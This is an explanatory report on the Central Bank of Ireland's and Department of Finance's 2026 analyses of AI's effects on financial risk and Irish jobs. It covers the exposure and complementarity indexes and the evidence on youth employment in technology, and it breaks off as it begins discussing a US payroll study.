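# The Central Bank of Ireland's 2026 Warnings on AI, Jobs and Financial Risk

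## What the Central Bank said in early 2026, and why Ireland matters

The Central Bank of Ireland is the country's monetary authority and financial regulator. In early 2026 it published two documents, a month apart, that dealt with the effects of artificial intelligence (AI). The first, the *Regulatory & Supervisory Outlook* (2026), appeared on 26 February. This yearly report covers the risks to financial firms and their customers, and how the Central Bank plans to supervise those firms. In the 2026 edition, the third, the Central Bank judged that the risks from data, models and AI had risen since the year before.

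The second document was a signed staff article on technology and work, published on 26 March alongside the Central Bank of Ireland's economic forecast and commentary, *Quarterly Bulletin No.1 2026* (2026). In the article, *Digital Transformation*, Yadav and McIndoe-Calder (2026) estimated that at least 14 per cent of workers may hold jobs that AI could affect heavily without much helping the people who do them. They saw a role for public policy in aiming retraining at the most exposed occupations and sectors.

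The February warning covers risks to banks, insurers, investment funds and payment firms. AI contributes to these risks because firms rely on models they may not understand, criminals use AI tools for fraud and cyberattacks, and investors have paid high prices for shares in AI companies. The Central Bank sorts its concerns into ten risk areas, none of which is employment. Where it mentions industries that may lose out from AI, it is concerned that their share and bond prices could swing. The March article is about workers and their skills, and its findings do not cover whether a bank or fund would survive a shock.

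The two warnings are easy to confuse because they came from the same institution within weeks of each other, and short summaries lose the difference. In The Irish Times' *Central Bank’s latest financial risk assessment makes for grim reading*, a picture caption listed "the disruption from AI" among the "big risks to the financial system". That is a fair summary of the February report, but further down the newspaper paraphrased the Central Bank's phrase about data, models and AI as "economic disruption from AI", which a reader could easily take to include lost jobs. Yadav and McIndoe-Calder's call to help workers came a month later and competed for attention with a war in the Middle East that had pushed up oil and gas prices. The Journal's *Energy shock caused by war in Iran could push inflation above 4%* (2026) covered the March Bulletin as a story about inflation. It also discussed investment,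 exports and housing, but did not mention the article on jobs.

The phrase "risk to the financial system" also needs care, because the Central Bank covers threats to the system as a whole in a separate publication, the twice-yearly Financial Stability Review. The Regulatory and Supervisory Outlook has a wider scope. The Central Bank organises it around four aims: protecting consumers and investors, keeping individual firms safe and sound, preserving the integrity of the financial system, and maintaining financial stability. An AI tool that treats loan applicants unfairly would therefore belong in the Outlook even if it put no bank in danger.

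### What the Central Bank can order and what it can only recommend

Ireland uses the euro, so its central bank does not set interest rates alone. It belongs to the Eurosystem, which consists of the European Central Bank (ECB) and the national central banks of the euro countries. The Central Bank of Ireland's *Strategic Role of the Central Bank* describes the bank's duty to contribute to the Eurosystem's monetary policy and to support the governor, who sits on the ECB's Governing Council. The Council aims for 2 per cent inflation over the medium term across the euro area. If unemployment rose only in Ireland, the Central Bank could not cut rates on its own.

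That seat in Frankfurt also helps explain why a central bank has staff working on jobs and skills. According to the Central Bank of Ireland's *Role of the Central Bank within the Eurosystem*, the analysis that staff prepare for the governor covers labour market issues as well as inflation forecasts, banking and the public finances. Wages and employment affect prices and spending, so a technology that changed who has work and what they earn would eventually show up in the forecasts.

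As a regulator, the Central Bank has much more direct power, because it can inspect firms and hold them to rules. Its mandate covers more than 3,300 firms and about 9,100 investment funds. (Its web page for the Outlook gives a figure of more than 12,000 entities, roughly the two combined.) Many of them serve customers abroad, and the Central Bank regards Ireland as a globally significant financial centre where trouble can start and spread quickly. The February report therefore contains instructions as well as analysis. Among other things, firms that deploy AI must make clear who is accountable for it and keep human oversight of its decisions.

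The Central Bank advises the government, but ministers don't have to follow its advice. In January 2026 the bank's governor, Gabriel Makhlouf, wrote to Simon Harris, the Tánaiste (deputy prime minister) and Minister for Finance, about the economic outlook and the year's regulatory priorities. The Central Bank has no power over employment policy, so it cannot pay for a training course or change the support that a laid-off worker receives. It can enforce much of what it asked of financial firms in February, but the retraining that Yadav and McIndoe-Calder proposed in March depends on ministers and public agencies.

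The March proposal also has weaker standing within the institution. The Central Bank of Ireland's *Research Publications* page describes signed articles as thematic analyses of general interest for understanding the Irish economy, published with the Bulletin in March, June, September and December. An editorial board or peer reviewers check the Central Bank's research before publication, but the views in it are the authors' own and "not necessarily those of Central Bank of Ireland". The call for targeted retraining therefore came, strictly speaking, from two staff members rather than the Central Bank itself.

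The Central Bank associated itself with the article to some degree. In the unsigned Comment that opens the Bulletin, the Central Bank of Ireland (2026) cited it in support of a milder statement, that there would "likely be a role for policy measures" to improve some groups' digital skills and their ability to move between occupations. It also described AI's effects on the job market as not yet fully understood. Robert Kelly, the Central Bank's director of economics and statistics, spoke of "our research" when he presented the one-in-seven figure. He emphasised the gains available to Ireland if the government pressed on with its National Digital and AI Strategy, helped firms to adopt AI and built up digital skills across the workforce. The official position in March was therefore favourable to the article's conclusion but less specific about what should follow from it.

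### An economy that leans on a few foreign companies

Neither warning followed a jump in unemployment. According to the Central Bank, 2.818 million people were at work in 2025, 2.2 per cent more than in 2024. Unemployment averaged 4.7 per cent of the labour force, up from 4.3 per cent the year before. The March forecast is for unemployment to rise gradually to 5.1 per cent by 2027 and stay there in 2028, while employment grows by a little under 2 per cent a year. Ireland is therefore close to full employment, and a problem confined to certain occupations or age groups could grow for some time before it showed up in the national averages.

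Yadav and McIndoe-Calder report that about one worker in five is in information and communications technology (ICT), finance or professional services. That is roughly 560,000 people, based on the 2025 employment figure. Much of their work involves text, numbers and code, the areas where recent AI systems are strongest.

Large multinational companies, many of them American, dominate Ireland's technology and pharmaceutical exports. According to the Central Bank, medical and pharmaceutical products made up more than half of goods exports in 2025, and polypeptide hormones, which are used in diabetes and weight-loss drugs, accounted for 95 per cent of that year's growth in goods exports. ICT brought in 62 per cent of services export earnings. A handful of companies can therefore move the national accounts, which makes gross domestic product (GDP) a poor guide to how Irish workers are doing. GDP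 grew by 12.3 per cent in 2025, but modified domestic demand, a measure of household, government and investment spending that filters out some of the multinationals' more distorting transactions, grew by 4.9 per cent. GDP then fell sharply in the first quarter of 2026, which the Central Bank of Ireland's *Quarterly Bulletin 2026:2* (2026) attributed to GDP's sensitivity to a small number of multinationals.

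The public finances have the same dependence. Officials use the term "excess corporation tax" for receipts that they estimate are not explained by activity in Ireland and that could disappear. The Central Bank estimated this excess at €16.5 billion for 2025. Without it and the receipts from the Apple state aid case, the year's budget surplus of €8.8 billion becomes a deficit of €7.6 billion. This matters for the argument about retraining because a government that wanted to spend heavily on displaced workers might have to do so just as the companies that had employed them were paying less tax.

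Technology jobs may also be easier to move than pharmaceutical ones. Drug manufacturers have invested heavily in their Irish plants, whereas service companies generally have less invested in the country, so the Central Bank calls activity and employment in multinational services more "footloose". Its forecasters did make one link between AI in financial markets and Irish jobs. They listed among the risks to the March forecast a large fall in share prices, caused by problems with the business models of AI-related companies, which could reduce exports, investment, employment and tax revenue in Ireland. This link appears in the economic forecast, which is separate from the supervisors' February report and the article on skills.

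AI was also bringing investment into Ireland. Martin O'Brien of the Central Bank told reporters that business investment had gained momentum towards the end of 2025, mostly among multinationals. The Journal reported that he pointed to data centres and other physical investment related to AI. Imports of office machines and data-processing equipment in the last quarter of 2025 were 94 per cent higher than a year earlier. The Central Bank's forecasters also said the economy could do better than their central forecast if global spending on AI raises Irish exports of computer and business services and the technology makes firms more productive. Ireland has more to gain or lose from AI than most countries, which is a large part of why it is a useful case.

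### Exposure and complementarity

In September 2025, Makhlouf had argued that AI could disrupt existing patterns of employment both by automating some tasks, and so replacing labour, and by complementing people's existing skills (Central Bank of Ireland, 2025). Irish studies try to distinguish these effects with two measures, and much of the confusion in public discussion comes from using one without the other.

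**Exposure** is how far the tasks of an occupation overlap with what AI can do. A payroll clerk enters hours into a system, checks them against contracts and answers routine questions about payslips. Software can do much of each task, so the clerk's exposure is high, while a roofer's is low. High exposure does not necessarily mean the clerk will lose the job. The employer might cut the post, or might keep the clerk to handle disputes and unusual cases that used to be delayed.

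**Complementarity** is how likely AI is to help a worker in an occupation rather than replace them. Yadav and McIndoe-Calder call this the potential for augmentation. A hospital doctor is also exposed to AI, since a program can read a scan, draft a letter or suggest a diagnosis. But patients want a person to examine them, and someone has to make the decisions and answer for mistakes. AI is therefore more likely to speed up the doctor's work than to replace the doctor, so complementarity is high. Economists worry most about occupations like the clerk's, which have high exposure and low complementarity.

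Both measures, at least as Ireland's Department of Finance used them in 2024, only rank occupations against one another, as officials warned in gov.ie's *Ministers McGrath and Burke publish ‘Artificial Intelligence*. The Department found that 63 per cent of Irish employment is exposed, which means that 63 per cent of workers are in occupations above a cutoff for exposure, not that AI can do 63 per cent of the country's work.

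Comparisons with other countries also need caution. In a conference presentation, *The emerging impact of AI on employment patterns in Ireland* (2026), Department official Damian Hrynczuk called Ireland's labour market one of the most exposed in the world. The Department itself had used the words "particularly exposed" in February 2026, according to The Irish Times' *Ireland and younger workers 'most exposed' to AI impact on jobs* (2026). GMA Network reported that the Department attributes this exposure to the high concentration of jobs in technology, science and financial services. Yet the average for advanced economies on the same measure is 60 per cent, just three percentage points below Ireland's figure, and Ireland is only "marginally" more exposed, according to gov.ie. Both descriptions can be true if rich countries as a group rank high. Ireland's dependence on a few foreign companies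 sets it apart more clearly.

Kelly blurred the distinction between the two measures in March, when he said that one in seven Irish workers "are exposed to the growth of AI". The Department estimates that more than six in ten are exposed. The two studies may use different thresholds for exposure, but most of the difference arises because the one in seven includes only workers whose jobs are both highly exposed to AI and unlikely to be helped by it, a condition Kelly left out.

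## 2024 to 2025: measuring which Irish jobs AI could affect

Most Irish figures on AI and jobs come from one method. Three American academics published a score for occupations' exposure to AI in 2021, economists at the International Monetary Fund (IMF) added an adjustment for complementarity in 2023, and Irish officials applied both to Irish employment in June 2024. The officials estimated that 63 per cent of employment was exposed to AI, and that figure has since appeared in government notes, conference talks and newspaper stories. Because of how the researchers built the scores, it is not a forecast of job losses, though readers often take it for one.

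### From AI applications to an exposure score

The exposure score is the AI Occupational Exposure index, or AIOE. Felten, Raj and Seamans (2023) describe how they built it in *How will Language Modelers like ChatGPT Affect Occupations and Industries?* They started with ten applications of AI, including image recognition, translation, speech recognition, reading comprehension, language modelling and strategy games. They took 52 human abilities, such as oral comprehension, inductive reasoning and arm-hand steadiness, from O\*NET, a US Department of Labor database that describes more than 800 occupations.

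They connected the two lists through an online survey on how closely each application relates to each ability. The respondents were gig workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, according to *Artificial intelligence and income inequality in Ireland* (Doorley, O'Connor and colleagues, 2026), which reuses the scores to simulate changes in household incomes. Oral comprehension, for instance, scored 0.89 for translation and 0.37 for image recognition. An ability's total exposure is the sum of its ten scores.

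An occupation's exposure is a weighted average of the totals for its abilities:

AIOE = Σ (A × L × I) ÷ Σ (L × I)

Here A is an ability's total exposure, L is how common the ability is in the occupation, I is how important it is there, and Σ means the sum over all 52 abilities. To take an example with invented numbers, suppose an occupation needed only two abilities, oral comprehension with a total exposure of 7 and arm-hand steadiness with a total of 3. If comprehension carried three times as much weight as steadiness, the occupation would score (3 × 7 + 1 × 3) ÷ 4, which is 6. With the weights reversed, it would score 4. Desk jobs rely more on abilities like comprehension, so they score near the top. The twenty most exposed occupations in the original index include actuaries, accountants, judges and financial managers.

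This calculation does not distinguish between AI helping workers and AI replacing them. A telemarketer's score would be the same whether a language model suggested what to say during a sales call or made the call itself.

### Adjusting for complementarity

Pizzinelli, Panton and colleagues (2023), in *Labor Market Exposure to AI*, tried to fill this gap for the IMF. They went back to O\*NET, which also records the conditions in which people work, and picked 11 of its 57 "work contexts" that they thought would affect whether employers use AI under human supervision or in place of a human. They added a measure of the education and training that each occupation requires, and sorted everything into six components:

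- communication, meaning face-to-face discussion and public speaking
- responsibility for results and for other people's health
- physical conditions, meaning work outdoors or close to other people
- criticality, meaning how serious errors are and how often and how freely the worker makes decisions
- routine, scored so that unstructured work with little automation gets a high value
- skills, meaning the length of education and training

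The components are included for different reasons. Societies may not want to leave a diagnosis or an aircraft to software alone, however good it is. Automating outdoor work would require expensive robots as well as AI. Occupations with long training have more room to teach their members to use AI. The complementarity score, written θ (theta), is the unweighted average of the six components, divided by 100. It ranges from 0.31 for hand cutters and trimmers to 0.78 for oral and maxillofacial surgeons, with a median of 0.58.

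The complementarity-adjusted index, or C-AIOE, lowers an occupation's exposure according to how far its θ exceeds the lowest one:

C-AIOE = AIOE × (1 − (θ − θmin))

Pizzinelli and colleagues found that lawyers and telemarketers have similar exposure but very different complementarity. They do not give exact scores for the two occupations, so the values below are illustrative and fall within the range of the Irish data.

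| | Telephone salesperson | Barrister |
|---|---|---|
| Exposure (AIOE) | 6.5 | 6.5 |
| Complementarity (θ) | 0.40 | 0.70 |
| Reduction (θ − 0.31) | 9 per cent | 39 per cent |
| C-AIOE | 5.9 | 4.0 |

A higher C-AIOE means a greater risk of replacement relative to other occupations. The salesperson's C-AIOE is only slightly below their exposure score, while the barrister's is well over a third lower. Actual Irish scores fall in the same range. Doorley and colleagues report 5.5 for financial accounts managers and 3.5 for supervisors in the building trades.

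Complementarity has more influence than exposure on an occupation's adjusted score, which matters when people use that score alone. On a chart that Hrynczuk showed in May 2026, the exposure of Irish occupations runs only from about 5 to 7, so the lowest score is less than 30 per cent below the highest. Complementarity can cut a score by as much as 47 per cent. Sewing machine operators, who have the lowest complementarity in the Irish version, get no reduction and finish with a C-AIOE of at least 5. That puts them above the barrister in the table, even though sewing is not one of the first jobs people associate with the risks of AI. The best-known Irish figures avoid this problem by treating exposure and complementarity separately.

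### What the government found in June 2024

The Department of Finance and the Department of Enterprise, Trade and Employment published *Artificial Intelligence: Friend or Foe?* on 11 June 2024. Its three reports are a summary with policy questions, a review of how AI could affect the economy, and the labour market analysis that produced the figures. The officials had exposure and complementarity scores for 323 occupations. Like the IMF, they split the occupations at the median of each score, which gave four groups.

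Occupations with high exposure to AI account for 63 per cent of Irish employment, three points above the average for advanced economies. This includes 33 per cent in occupations that AI is likely to help, because their complementarity is also high, and 30 per cent in occupations where AI could substitute for workers. The other 37 per cent has low exposure. Silicon Republic's *Jury still out on benefits versus costs of AI* (2024) reported that the group at risk of substitution covers 72 occupations and more than 800,000 workers. RTÉ, the public broadcaster, listed laboratory technicians, accountants and telephone salespeople among them, so the group is not confined to low-paid office work.

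Ireland's 30 per cent is not unusual. Pizzinelli and colleagues put 32 per cent of British workers and 29.7 per cent of American workers in the same group, using surveys from 2022 and 2019 respectively. If Ireland is more vulnerable than Britain and the United States, the share of its workers in these occupations does not explain why.

The difference between men and women is much larger than the difference between countries. *The Future of Work* (Wilson, 2024), a presentation by an economist at the Nevin Economic Research Institute, reports that 76 per cent of women work in highly exposed roles, compared with 51 per cent of men. Women hold more of the administrative, secretarial and customer service jobs, which combine high exposure with low complementarity, while men hold more of the farming and construction jobs, where exposure is low. The IMF's figures for the United States show a smaller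 gap, with 68 per cent of women and 51 per cent of men in highly exposed roles.

The officials who did the labour market analysis later published a version of it in the *Journal for Labour Market Research*, dated 6 December 2025, as *Occupational exposures, complementarity and the potential consequences of A.I* (Williamson, Coates and colleagues, 2025). They found that exposure to AI and complementarity (how likely AI is to help workers in a job) both rise with education. In the British data that Pizzinelli and colleagues used, more than half of graduates were in occupations that AI is likely to help, compared with 17 per cent of the least educated workers. But 36 per cent of graduates were in the group at risk of substitution, compared with 26 per cent of the least educated.

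The officials also found that exposure rises with earnings, and according to gov.ie they took this as a sign that higher earners stand to benefit most. Exposure alone cannot support that conclusion. Doorley and colleagues sorted Irish workers by household income and found more workers with high exposure in the upper part of the distribution, but no clear pattern in complementarity except at the extremes. There were more of the most complementary occupations at the very top and more of the least complementary at the very bottom.

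The most exposed sectors are finance and insurance, and information and communications. The least exposed is agriculture, forestry and fishing. Smyth (2025) notes in *How AI is transforming the Irish Labour Market* that the 2024 study found 94 per cent of workers in information and communications to be in highly exposed occupations, mostly with low complementarity. Because Ireland depends on foreign technology companies, this is probably more worrying than the national figure of 63 per cent. It also helps to explain why Dublin has the highest regional share of workers in exposed occupations, at 71 per cent.

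Williamson and colleagues found that younger Irish workers were more exposed to AI than older ones. The IMF economists found no consistent relationship between age and exposure across their six countries, but among workers in exposed occupations, the young were less likely to be in those that AI could help. Wilson adds that older workers are less likely to take part in lifelong learning, so lower exposure does not necessarily make them safer if their jobs change.

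### Why the index cannot count lost jobs

The main reason is that exposure is measured against the median, and half of all occupations will always lie above it, whatever AI can do. If AI became twice as capable at every task, the order of occupations would stay the same, and so would the 63 per cent. The figure would also stay the same if no one used AI again. It can change when workers move between occupations or when researchers revise the order. Pizzinelli and colleagues say that neither measure is suited to producing a headline figure for how many workers are exposed in absolute terms.

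Many people nevertheless took mainly the headline figures from the study. The Irish Examiner's *Irish labour market more exposed to AI than most advanced economies* said that AI "will substitute 30% of jobs", although the officials had described only a risk, and a relative one. Wilson's slides present the 33 and 30 per cent as shares of highly exposed jobs, when they are shares of all employment. If her version were right, only about 19 per cent of workers would be in the group at risk, and more than a third of the highly exposed jobs would belong to neither group. The 14 per cent that Central Bank staff published in March 2026 is a separate estimate and does not show that the risk had halved since 2024.

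Splitting occupations at the median θ can also put very similar ones in opposite groups. For example, two occupations with an exposure of 6.5 and θ values of 0.57 and 0.59 have adjusted scores of 4.8 and 4.7, which are too close to say with confidence that one is safer than the other. But because the IMF's median is 0.58, the first counts as at risk of substitution and the second as likely to benefit. This would be a problem for anyone using the groups to decide who gets help with retraining.

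The measure of complementarity also relies more on the researchers' judgement than the measure of exposure does. Pizzinelli and colleagues chose the 11 work contexts and gave the six components equal weight because they lacked evidence on which matters most. They tested this choice by leaving out one component at a time, and concluded that no single component dominates the result. A harder problem is that θ partly measures what people will accept, which can change. If patients and courts came to trust AI without a human in charge, the protection that θ describes would weaken. The IMF economists allow for this with an optional weight on the adjustment. At half weight, the barrister's score in the table would rise from 4.0 to 5.2 and the salesperson's from 5.9 to 6.2, which would roughly halve the gap between them. A high θ also doesn't protect everyone in an occupation, because workers who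 can't use the new tools may lose out even as demand for their occupation grows.

The scores describe occupations as they are, so they leave out important effects such as new tasks and new kinds of job. They also rely on American descriptions of work, assuming that an occupation involves much the same activities everywhere. And they treat each country separately. Pizzinelli and colleagues point out that foreign firms could use AI to take work back to their home countries, which would eliminate jobs even where few local employers had adopted the technology. This may be one of the more serious omissions for Ireland, given its large American employers. An Irish support centre could close because of software running in California, and the Irish index would reflect only how exposed the centre's occupations were to AI.

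The index also predates ChatGPT. The government warned in 2024 that the index's ten applications are all "narrow" AI and leave out later developments such as document summarisation and search based on language models. The index doesn't cover robots either. In March 2023 Felten and colleagues tried to update it by counting only language modelling, one of the ten applications. The overall order barely changed, and the new scores had a correlation of 0.979 with the old ones, where 1 would mean a perfect match. Telemarketers did move to first place, and university teachers filled much of the top twenty.

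This suggests that the officials would have found broadly the same occupations exposed if they had used the language-model version. But Felten and colleagues changed only the weights on the applications. They kept the earlier survey answers about which abilities each application relates to, so the test could not capture anything language models had learned to do since that survey.

By November 2026, AI systems could use browsers and office software to carry out multi-step work under human direction (Mouchel, Bouquet and Sheffi, 2026, *Who Counts as Exposed?*). The Center for AI Safety's *The AI Wage Loss Dashboard Is Live* reports that, on a test of real freelance projects in fields such as architecture and game development, the share that the best AI agent completed to a professional standard rose from 2.5 to 15.8 per cent in eight months. Brand and Burnham (2026) caution in *What do “economic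 value” benchmarks tell us?* that such projects are self-contained, so even a high score would not mean that AI could do a whole profession's work.

Newer indexes differ on which occupations are most exposed to AI. *AI and jobs. A review of theory, estimates, and evidence* (2025) compared five measures and found very different occupations at the top of each list. The scores in *A theory-based AI automation exposure index* (2025) are negatively correlated with those of Felten and colleagues, so occupations that rank high on one list tend to rank lower on the other.

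Mouchel and colleagues investigated the cause of one such disagreement. They had seven AI models rate 18,796 combinations of occupation and task, asking whether AI could at least halve the time a task takes without loss of quality, and compared the results with a widely used index from 2023. Most of the gap came from tasks that AI could speed up only with extra software or access to a company's internal data. The 2023 index gives such tasks half credit. The version of the new index fitted to actual use of AI counted fewer exposed workers than the 2023 index when these tasks got half credit, but more when they got none. They argue that data cannot settle how much credit to give, so anyone who uses an index for policy should report the alternatives and repeat the measurement as AI changes. In May 2026 the Department of Finance was still using the scores from its 2024 study.

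The Irish figures help identify kinds of work that deserve watching. Clerical work is a fairly safe choice because the IMF economists found that clerical jobs have high exposure to AI and consistently low complementarity. The figures are much less useful for accountants or programmers, whose classification depends more on what employers and clients will trust AI to do.

### The Expert Group sees an opportunity

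Smyth's note came out on 6 November 2025. Smyth wrote it for the Expert Group on Future Skills Needs, which advises the government on the skills the economy will need. Smyth repeated the 2024 study's figures of 63, 33 and 30 per cent, but concluded that there was "considerable upside potential" for Ireland, with AI helping to raise productivity and ease labour shortages.

The case rests on how quickly Ireland was adopting AI and how many people had relevant skills. Just over 15 per cent of Irish enterprises used AI in 2024, up from 8 per cent in 2023. In 2023, 73 per cent of people in Ireland had at least basic digital skills, compared with 56 per cent across the European Union. The country had 173,400 ICT specialists in 2024, over 50 per cent more than before the pandemic. Ireland ranked fourth in Europe for its concentration of workers with AI skills, according to LinkedIn data. The share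 of Irish job adverts on Indeed that mention AI had doubled since 2023.

These are good reasons to think Ireland can adopt AI faster than its neighbours, but they are much weaker evidence of how the 30 per cent of workers in the at-risk group will fare. A software engineer who adds machine learning to a LinkedIn profile raises Ireland's ranking, but that doesn't help a payroll clerk whose employer has bought a new system. Faster adoption could put the clerk's job at risk sooner.

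The Irish Government's *Ireland’s AI job market doubles in two years, signalling strong economic momentum* (2025), the press release for the note, announced that AI jobs had doubled, but the figure that had doubled was the share of advertisements on Indeed containing AI terms. That share can rise while the total number of vacancies falls, and an advertisement may mention AI because the employer wants, for example, an accountant who can use a chatbot.

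Smyth was more cautious than the press release about jobs as a whole. The note calls the effect on overall employment "less clear cut" and says it is unclear how far technology companies would cut workers or redeploy them. Its only direct evidence on staffing came from a 2024 Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) survey of more than 5,000 small and medium-sized firms in seven countries. The Irish firms, a third of which used generative AI, reported little effect on how many staff they needed. The survey left out large companies, which are far more likely to use AI. According to the OECD, just over 40 per cent of large companies use it, compared with 12 per cent of small ones.

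## February and March 2026: had AI already reduced hiring of young people?

The 2024 scores rank occupations by what AI might do to them, so they can't show whether employers have begun to act. In early 2026 two Irish institutions looked for signs of this in employment and hiring figures. On 18 February the Department of Finance reported early evidence that AI was weakening employment in the most exposed sectors, mainly among young people in technology. A month later the Central Bank judged that AI was probably not the main reason young people were finding it harder to get work. The two conclusions mostly concern different things, so they conflict less than they seem to. Neither institution had data that could identify AI as the cause.

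### A 20 per cent fall in young technology workers

The Department of Finance published *AI and the Irish Labour Market* in the first 2026 volume of *Economic Insights*, its series of short research notes. Officials sorted sectors into groups at high, medium and low risk from AI, and compared how employment in each group had changed between 2023 and 2025. The high-risk group covers technology, finance, insurance, real estate, law, accounting, defence and retail, according to *Entry-level tech and finance workers in Ireland are losing their jobs* (Munis, 2026). Construction and health are among the low-risk sectors.

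Reuters reported in *AI adoption already hitting Irish graduate jobs, Ireland’s finance agency says* that employment grew by about 4 per cent in high-risk sectors, 4.5 per cent in medium-risk ones and 6.25 per cent in low-risk ones. The differences by age are much larger than the small gap between high-risk and medium-risk sectors. Employment of 15 to 29 year-olds fell by 1 per cent in the high-risk sectors and by 20 per cent in technology, where employment of people aged 30 to 59 rose by 12 per cent.

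In sectors with less exposure to AI, employment grew faster among younger workers than among older ones. The officials argued that this ruled out a general downturn for young people as the explanation. The check is sensible, but it excludes only causes that affect young people in every sector. If a slump limited to technology firms had led them to stop hiring graduates, the figures would look the same even if AI had no effect.

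Grouping people by sector is also an imprecise way to look for effects on occupations. A receptionist at a software company counts as high risk, while a payroll clerk in a hospital counts as low risk, even though clerical work is among the kinds of work AI is most likely to replace.

In May, Hrynczuk presented newer figures comparing average employment in the year to March 2026 with the average in the year to March 2024. The table shows them beside the February results.

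| Growth in employment, per cent | All ages, February | All ages, May | Ages 15 to 29, May |
|---|---|---|---|
| High-risk sectors | about 4 | 1.5 | −4.3 |
| Medium-risk sectors | 4.5 | 6.6 | 7.3 |
| Low-risk sectors | 6.25 | 5.0 | 5.2 |
| Whole economy | | 4.5 | 2.4 |

The update strengthens the Department's case in one respect, because the decline among young people in high-risk sectors grew from 1 per cent to 4.3 per cent. But growth no longer falls steadily as risk rises, because medium-risk sectors grew faster than low-risk ones. Moving the window by a few quarters also cut growth in the high-risk group from about 4 per cent to 1.5 per cent, a big change for a group that includes both finance and retail. Either the estimates are volatile or the officials moved some sectors between groups.

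In Hrynczuk's chart for technology, employment of 15 to 29 year-olds in the first quarter of 2026 was 37.5 per cent below its level three years earlier, while employment of people aged 30 to 59 was 8.3 per cent above. The figure for younger workers compares two single quarters in one sector, so chance could account for some of the fall. Hrynczuk called the findings "early signals, not final conclusions".

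All these figures count people at work, so they don't show whether young people lost jobs or never got them. The figures also change as workers move into the older age group. Suppose a company employs 800 people aged 22 to 29, with 100 at each age. Over two years, 200 of them turn 30. If the company hires only 40 young replacements, its count of young workers falls by 20 per cent and its count of older workers rises, although it has dismissed nobody. A hiring boom in 2021 and 2022 followed by a freeze would produce the same pattern, whatever caused the freeze.

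The Department described the adjustment to AI as happening "mainly through changes in hiring and entry". In The Irish Times' account, that remark follows a summary of American research, and Irish employment totals alone can't confirm it. It is plausible, though, because junior staff do more of the tasks that are easy to automate, and pausing recruitment costs a firm less than making people redundant. The claim in the headline of Munis's article, that young workers were "losing their jobs thanks to AI", went further than the Department's.

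Officials also pointed to job advertisements. AI terms appeared in more than 11 per cent of Irish postings on the jobs site Indeed in November 2025, up from 4 per cent two years earlier and around three times the share in the European Union or the United States. (The Department added that the share had doubled in the first year and almost doubled in the second. That would have taken it from 4 to about 15 per cent, so at least one of these figures must be loose.)

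The postings are good evidence that Irish employers are interested in AI, but they don't show that employers need fewer junior staff. The Department acknowledged that it didn't know how broadly firms were using AI, and that adoption might be concentrated in large multinational technology companies. Strong demand for AI skills isn't always good for employment. Healy's *AI is coming for young Irish people's jobs* cites an IMF finding that, five years after these skills first appeared in job postings, employment was 3.5 per cent lower in regions with more demand for them.

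In its press release, the Department of Finance (2026) wrote that AI "may be beginning to influence employment patterns". The department's researchers thought it might be premature to attribute the changes solely to AI. They thought a mix of AI and the usual ups and downs of graduate recruitment was more likely, according to Gizmodo's *AI Is Starting to Show an Impact in Early-Career Jobs*.

### The Central Bank looks at unemployment instead

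While trying to explain why unemployment rose in 2025, the Central Bank of Ireland considered whether AI had already reduced hiring of young people. Its analysis, Box E of the March Bulletin, uses employers' payroll tax returns to count hirings and separations, which include resignations, redundancies and expired contracts. It uses the Labour Force Survey to measure the rates at which people move between work, unemployment and inactivity (neither working nor looking for work).

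Average hirings fell by 2.9 per cent in 2025, to 306,000, and separations fell by 0.8 per cent, to 291,000. The Central Bank took this to mean that firms were recruiting more cautiously rather than laying people off on a large scale. Hiring fell by 4 per cent in retail and accommodation, among the largest declines of any sector. Overall job turnover had been slowing since 2022, from 14.4 per cent of jobs to 12 per cent.

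The number of unemployed people rose by 14,100, and those aged 15 to 24 made up 30 per cent of the increase. The Central Bank's economists estimated how much of the increase came from population growth by holding each age group's unemployment rate at its 2024 level. Population growth alone would have added only about 2,300 people. Changes in unemployment rates added the other 11,800, and the young contributed most.

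The economists had ordinary explanations for this. Young people hold 28.3 per cent of the jobs in retail and accommodation but 11.5 per cent of jobs overall, so a slowdown in consumer businesses affects them first. New entrants also rely on other people changing jobs and freeing up junior posts. The number of 15- to 24-year-olds has been growing and should keep growing until 2031, increasing competition for those posts.

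In the Bulletin's Comment, the Central Bank concluded that AI was unlikely to be "the most prominent reason to date" for young people's lower job-finding rate (the share of unemployed people who move into work in a given period). It argued that the most significant changes had come in sectors such as accommodation and food services, which employ many young people but involve fewer tasks that AI can do.

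Box E gives this conclusion less support than the Comment implies. The job-finding rate was 31.8 per cent in both 2024 and 2025, though this was lower than in 2022. Box E contains no separate rate for young people, and its hiring figures by sector cover workers of all ages. The 4 per cent fall in hirings in retail and accommodation isn't far from the overall fall of 2.9 per cent. There is no separate hiring figure for technology, where the Department had found the problem.

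The share of unemployed people who were still unemployed a quarter later did rise in 2025, by 1.2 percentage points to 41.8 per cent. But the share who moved into inactivity fell by the same 1.2 points. On these figures, unemployment lasted longer because fewer people gave up looking, not because fewer found work. The 2025 rates cover only the first three quarters, so they miss the autumn, when unemployment fell from 5.3 to 4.4 per cent as students went back to college.

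Munis lists retail among the Department's high-risk sectors, whereas the Central Bank used retail and accommodation to explain youth unemployment without AI. A fall in shop hiring could therefore support either institution's account. Accommodation and food are safer examples of the Central Bank's point, because software doesn't do physical work such as cleaning rooms and serving food.

The Central Bank's judgement would still be correct if AI were a secondary cause of young people's difficulties, or the main cause in one sector. A footnote in Box E cites the Department's results as early evidence of AI's influence on the labour market.

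### Why both findings can be true

The Department measured employment within sectors, while the Central Bank was concerned with the chance of finding any job. If an unemployed computing graduate can't get work as a programmer and takes a job in a hotel, youth employment in technology is lower than it would have been, but the job-finding rate still rises. In Hrynczuk's figures, employment of 15 to 29 year-olds fell by 4.3 per cent in high-risk sectors but grew by 2.4 per cent across the economy, so gains elsewhere outweighed the losses.

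The age groups differ too. The Central Bank's group covers 15 to 24 year-olds, including a lot of students looking for shop and bar work. Many graduates are 22 or older when they start their first professional job, so they are too old for this group three or four years into their careers. The Department's group runs to 29 and includes more of the people a software company would hire.

Some graduates also go straight from college into work, so they never count as unemployed and are not included in the job-finding rate. They are counted instead in the rate at which people move from inactivity into employment, which did fall, by half a percentage point to 7.6 per cent. That rate covers all ages, so the fall is only weak evidence about graduates, but a poor market for technology graduates would be more likely to show up there than in the figure the Central Bank emphasised.

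### The American payroll study

The Department relied partly on US research for evidence that AI was the cause. It cited a finding that, since ChatGPT's release in November 2022, employment of workers aged 22 to 25 had fallen by 16 per cent in the occupations most exposed to AI, relative to less exposed ones.

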